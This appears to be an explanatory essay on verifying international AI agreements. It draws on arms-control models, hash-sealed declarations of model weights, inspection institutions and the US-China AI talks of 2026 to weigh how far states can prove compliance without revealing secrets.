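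If a violation takes tens of thousands of chips, counting chips makes the search for undeclared holdings much more like the search for a secret enrichment plant. The hidden site has a location, a power supply and a staff, and inspectors who miss it one year may find it the next. If several independent methods found nothing, that would be a good reason to believe the declaration was complete. But a violation might take only two servers in a back room. These use only about 20 kilowatts and look like any other office equipment, so a search that found nothing would be only slightly stronger evidence against hidden chips than against hidden files.

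## How much inspectors may see, and whether governments would agree (2026)

Inspectors would have to search a great many back rooms to find two undeclared servers in one of them, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors do that. Even a government that is keeping the rules can have good reasons to refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control, because access that proves compliance also gives a rival information it could exploit.

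### The price of proof

The model has two states, one of which could secretly build a new weapon. The other can offer concessions in return for a promise not to build it, and can attack or arm itself if it suspects cheating. An agreement lasts only if monitoring detects cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

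Coe and Vaynman write the condition for deterring a secret cheat as an inequality. Without the discount they apply to future gains, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much more the cheating state values success than punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheating state loses once its cheating becomes known.

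Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, in any unit of value, and that the effort has a 10% chance of success. Then

(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4,

so τ has to be at least 33%. If the chance of success were 20%, τ would have to be at least 87.5%. The faster a state could arm, the more closely others have to watch it.

Suppose the watched state can safely give inspectors enough access to detect half of all such efforts, but any more would expose weaknesses its rival could attack. With the slower weapon, any detection rate between 33% and 50% is acceptable to both governments. No rate is acceptable to both with the faster weapon, so they keep paying for weapons even though an agreement would leave them better off.

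The model predicts that the two states would always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow enough inspection to make cheating futile without weakening its security, so on this view distrust alone does not prevent arms control.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

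Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This fits the years just before the 2003 war, but it fits the early 1990s less well. Iraq was then still concealing most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Their model also assumes that monitoring can miss a cheat but never makes an honest state look guilty. In Iraq, when two sets of bomb records disagreed, inspectors could not be sure that the discrepancy meant cheating.

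The conflict between proof and secrecy is worse for some items than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, where work is slow and hard to disguise. To check the ban on making bombs, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Training a leading AI model is like producing the material, while keeping a copy of one is more like making the bomb. Their model also implies that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a hidden first weapon changes the balance of power more than a hidden 101st. An agreement to delete every copy of an AI model would therefore need the most intrusive inspections.

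### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In August 2026, Daley's *Proving the Negative* applied this argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A monitor checking a declaration might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

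Even bare monthly totals may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. The rival can also store the totals and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so a government deciding what to disclose today has to allow for future tools.

Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears espionage hands over less data, leaving its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely, because it is also more useful for spying.

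The test ban talks of 1963 show how political the argument over access can become. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with opponents presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody could verify an agreement.

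To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the answer to the inspectors' question from all other information, and that let the host check what information has left the building. Daley says it is "conjecture" whether this could work against a hostile state. The imagined agreement is also modest, since it gives each side warning of the other's large training runs without capping them. Daley concedes that a government expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

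### When the declared item is the secret

The conflict is sharper for model weights because the declared item is itself what the host wants to protect. An inspector who can read a model's weights can copy them, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure a can of plutonium without taking any away. In Coe and Vaynman's examples, inspectors might learn where to bomb or whom to recruit, but a copied model could give them the weapon itself.

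Letting inspectors run the model without reading the weights is safer, but with unlimited questions they could use the answers to train an imitation. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed would avoid this by releasing only the result of each test. If the result is "pass" or "fail", it reveals at most one bit. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from a few thousand such tests.

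Even a few bits can be valuable, however. Suppose a list records that a company finished a five-trillion-parameter model in March and keeps copies in four named buildings. A rival would learn from it how far ahead the company is, and a thief would know where to break in. Governments may therefore refuse to hand over the list itself, before anyone has discussed what inspectors may open.

### A sealed list

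North Korea has the same objection to declaring its nuclear sites, since a complete list would also be a list of targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that North Korea use hashes, or file fingerprints, to commit to a full list at the start of talks and then reveal the entries one at a time.

Suppose a government holds three models. It writes an entry for each, adds a secret random number to each entry, and computes a hash. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

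| Entry | Sealed text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A, two copies, northern data centre | 4f2 |
| 2 | Model B, one copy, southern data centre | a91 |
| 3 | Model C, one copy, military site | 0d7 |

The government joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, which gives c38. It then joins c38 to 0d7 and hashes again, which gives 6e5. It publishes only 6e5, and nobody can work out the list's contents from those characters.

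Six months later the two sides agree to open entry 2. The government hands over the text and random number for that entry, along with the hashes 4f2 and 0d7. Inspectors hash the entry and get a91. They join 4f2 to a91 and get c38, then join c38 to 0d7 and get 6e5. This matches the published value, so entry 2 was on the original list with exactly the same wording. If the government had changed "one copy" to "two copies", the final hash would have been different. Inspectors can now visit the southern data centre, and they have learned nothing about Model C.

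Without the random numbers, inspectors who received 0d7 could hash every plausible entry until one matched. In Philippe and colleagues' scheme, the other side also supplies a random number, which proves that the government sealed the list after receiving that number. Each government can choose a hash method it trusts, because the two methods can be combined so that the seal holds if either is sound.

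If the government also has a Model D but left it off the list, every step above still works. Inspectors can open all three entries, visit all the sites and find everything in order, because none of the checks involves Model D. The seal fixes what the government declared and when, but it does not ensure that the list is complete.

Philippe and colleagues offer a partial answer for physical sites. They divide the map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points (7 × 6 × 60 × 60), each about a mile from the next, and give every point its own sealed entry, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspected a site, it would name the point and North Korea would have to open only that entry. A listed site could wait its turn for inspection, but an unlisted one would call for a special inspection. North Korea could not quietly add a site to the list after the Americans had named it. The risk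 of being caught is meant to encourage an honest list. But a special inspection would still require access, and North Korea refused that kind of inspection in 1993.

The grid suits data centres because they stay in one place, but it does little for weights, which a company can send elsewhere in a few hours without satellites detecting it. A government could instead index the entries by each model's hash, so that inspectors who found a file could ask whether it was on the list, though a cheat could get around this by changing one weight.

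Sealing does solve some other problems with listing models. A company that produces thousands of fine-tuned versions a year could seal an updated list every week with almost no effort. Philippe and colleagues suggest including a hash of the last seal in each new one, so that the company cannot go back and change an earlier list.

Nuclear arms control researchers have taken up related ideas. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes how a state could limit its deployed missiles without a treaty. The state would seal a declaration of its silos, let a public random number choose some of them, and use satellite images to show that those were empty. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about sealed data without opening it. In the three-entry example, the government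 could prove that its listed copies totaled no more than five, but that total would also leave out Model D.

### Who inspects, and who has to accuse

Who inspects also affects how much a host is willing to show. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University studied 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that agreements among many states used an institution's inspectors roughly ten times as often as agreements between two states did. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

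Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new institution. It might have trouble keeping staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A company might reasonably worry that an inspector who had seen its data centre would be working for a competitor a year later.

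The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, suggests drawing on countries without leading AI laboratories, since they have none to favour and could make less use of a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia but admits that Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral. Even an ally without such laboratories could pass what it learned to the United States.

An institution also needs grounds for sending inspectors, and governments have been unwilling to accuse each other. The institution that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies supply voluntarily. An anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors could also make routine visits to the largest sites, and members could still request inspections.

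The idea deals directly with the reluctance to accuse, since a government that receives inspectors because of an electricity reading has suffered no insult. Much depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose the institution monitors 10,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and the alarm detects a violation 90% of the time but also goes off at 1% of innocent sites each month. It would produce about 100 false alarms a month, and the chance that any particular alarm was real would be

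0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

Frequent false alarms would make inspections routine and help remove their stigma, but would also expose a hundred innocent sites a month to foreign inspectors. A less sensitive alarm would spare those sites but miss more violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the question of how sensitive to make the alarm to later work, though no setting would help much with hidden copies of weights.

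Ten of the clauses they studied forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in agreements between two states, but an AI treaty with many members could adopt both rules. Hiding a data centre underground would then be a breach, whatever its chips were used for.

### Whether an AI agreement is possible

Panda and McKeon argue that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements, and they expect the same for AI. They warn against designing for the worst imaginable case and want researchers to prepare the technical work even while an agreement seems unlikely.

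Another Uppsala study gives this view some support. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START I, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues think negotiating politics explain such cases better than the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the ability to insist on inspecting the other. The scores depend partly on the chosen weights, but only very unusual weights would put a convention without inspectors near the top.

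Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggered checks for AI to be much easier to obtain than deep access to systems or training data. By comparison, nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the Uppsala database.

Political conditions can change quickly, though. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest at home can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, there may be little time to invent a verification system once the opportunity arrives. Scientists spent two decades working out how to monitor nuclear tests before there was a treaty to use their work, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to allow that much time.

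In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in *Arms Control Today*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. They call on governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later options. The case for acting early is especially strong for model weights, because nobody can reliably count the copies of a model that developers finished before monitoring began.

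Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work on the problem together, though the joint paper by Shih and colleagues does not commit either government to anything. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each side could check. It groups the methods by whether they use oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Joint development matters because neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other built alone.

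Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They believe China wants an agreement because it intends to cheat, while American law would oblige American companies to comply. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled staff. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies could last five to ten years.

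Some of this argument is weaker than it looks. Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example is Germany's rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but they acknowledge that other governments knew about it and chose not to act. Better inspectors would not have prevented that failure to respond. States also usually want verification because they expect the other side to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement with good enough monitoring works even between states that do not trust each other at all.

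Dodge and Hochberg's objection to counting models is much stronger. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the essay containing this passage.) But their own policy of denying China computing power would face a similar difficulty, because a government would also have to find out where the chips are and who is using them. They describe smuggled Nvidia chips and Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

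Official talks have not reached any of these questions. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the talks that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 were called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" by the White House and the "AI Dialogue" by Beijing, and both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

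The two presidents then met in Shenzhen. On 19 November Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that by 28 November neither side had explained how this would work. To check compliance, an inspector would have to see inside the other country's military command systems, which are among the last places either government would open to a rival.
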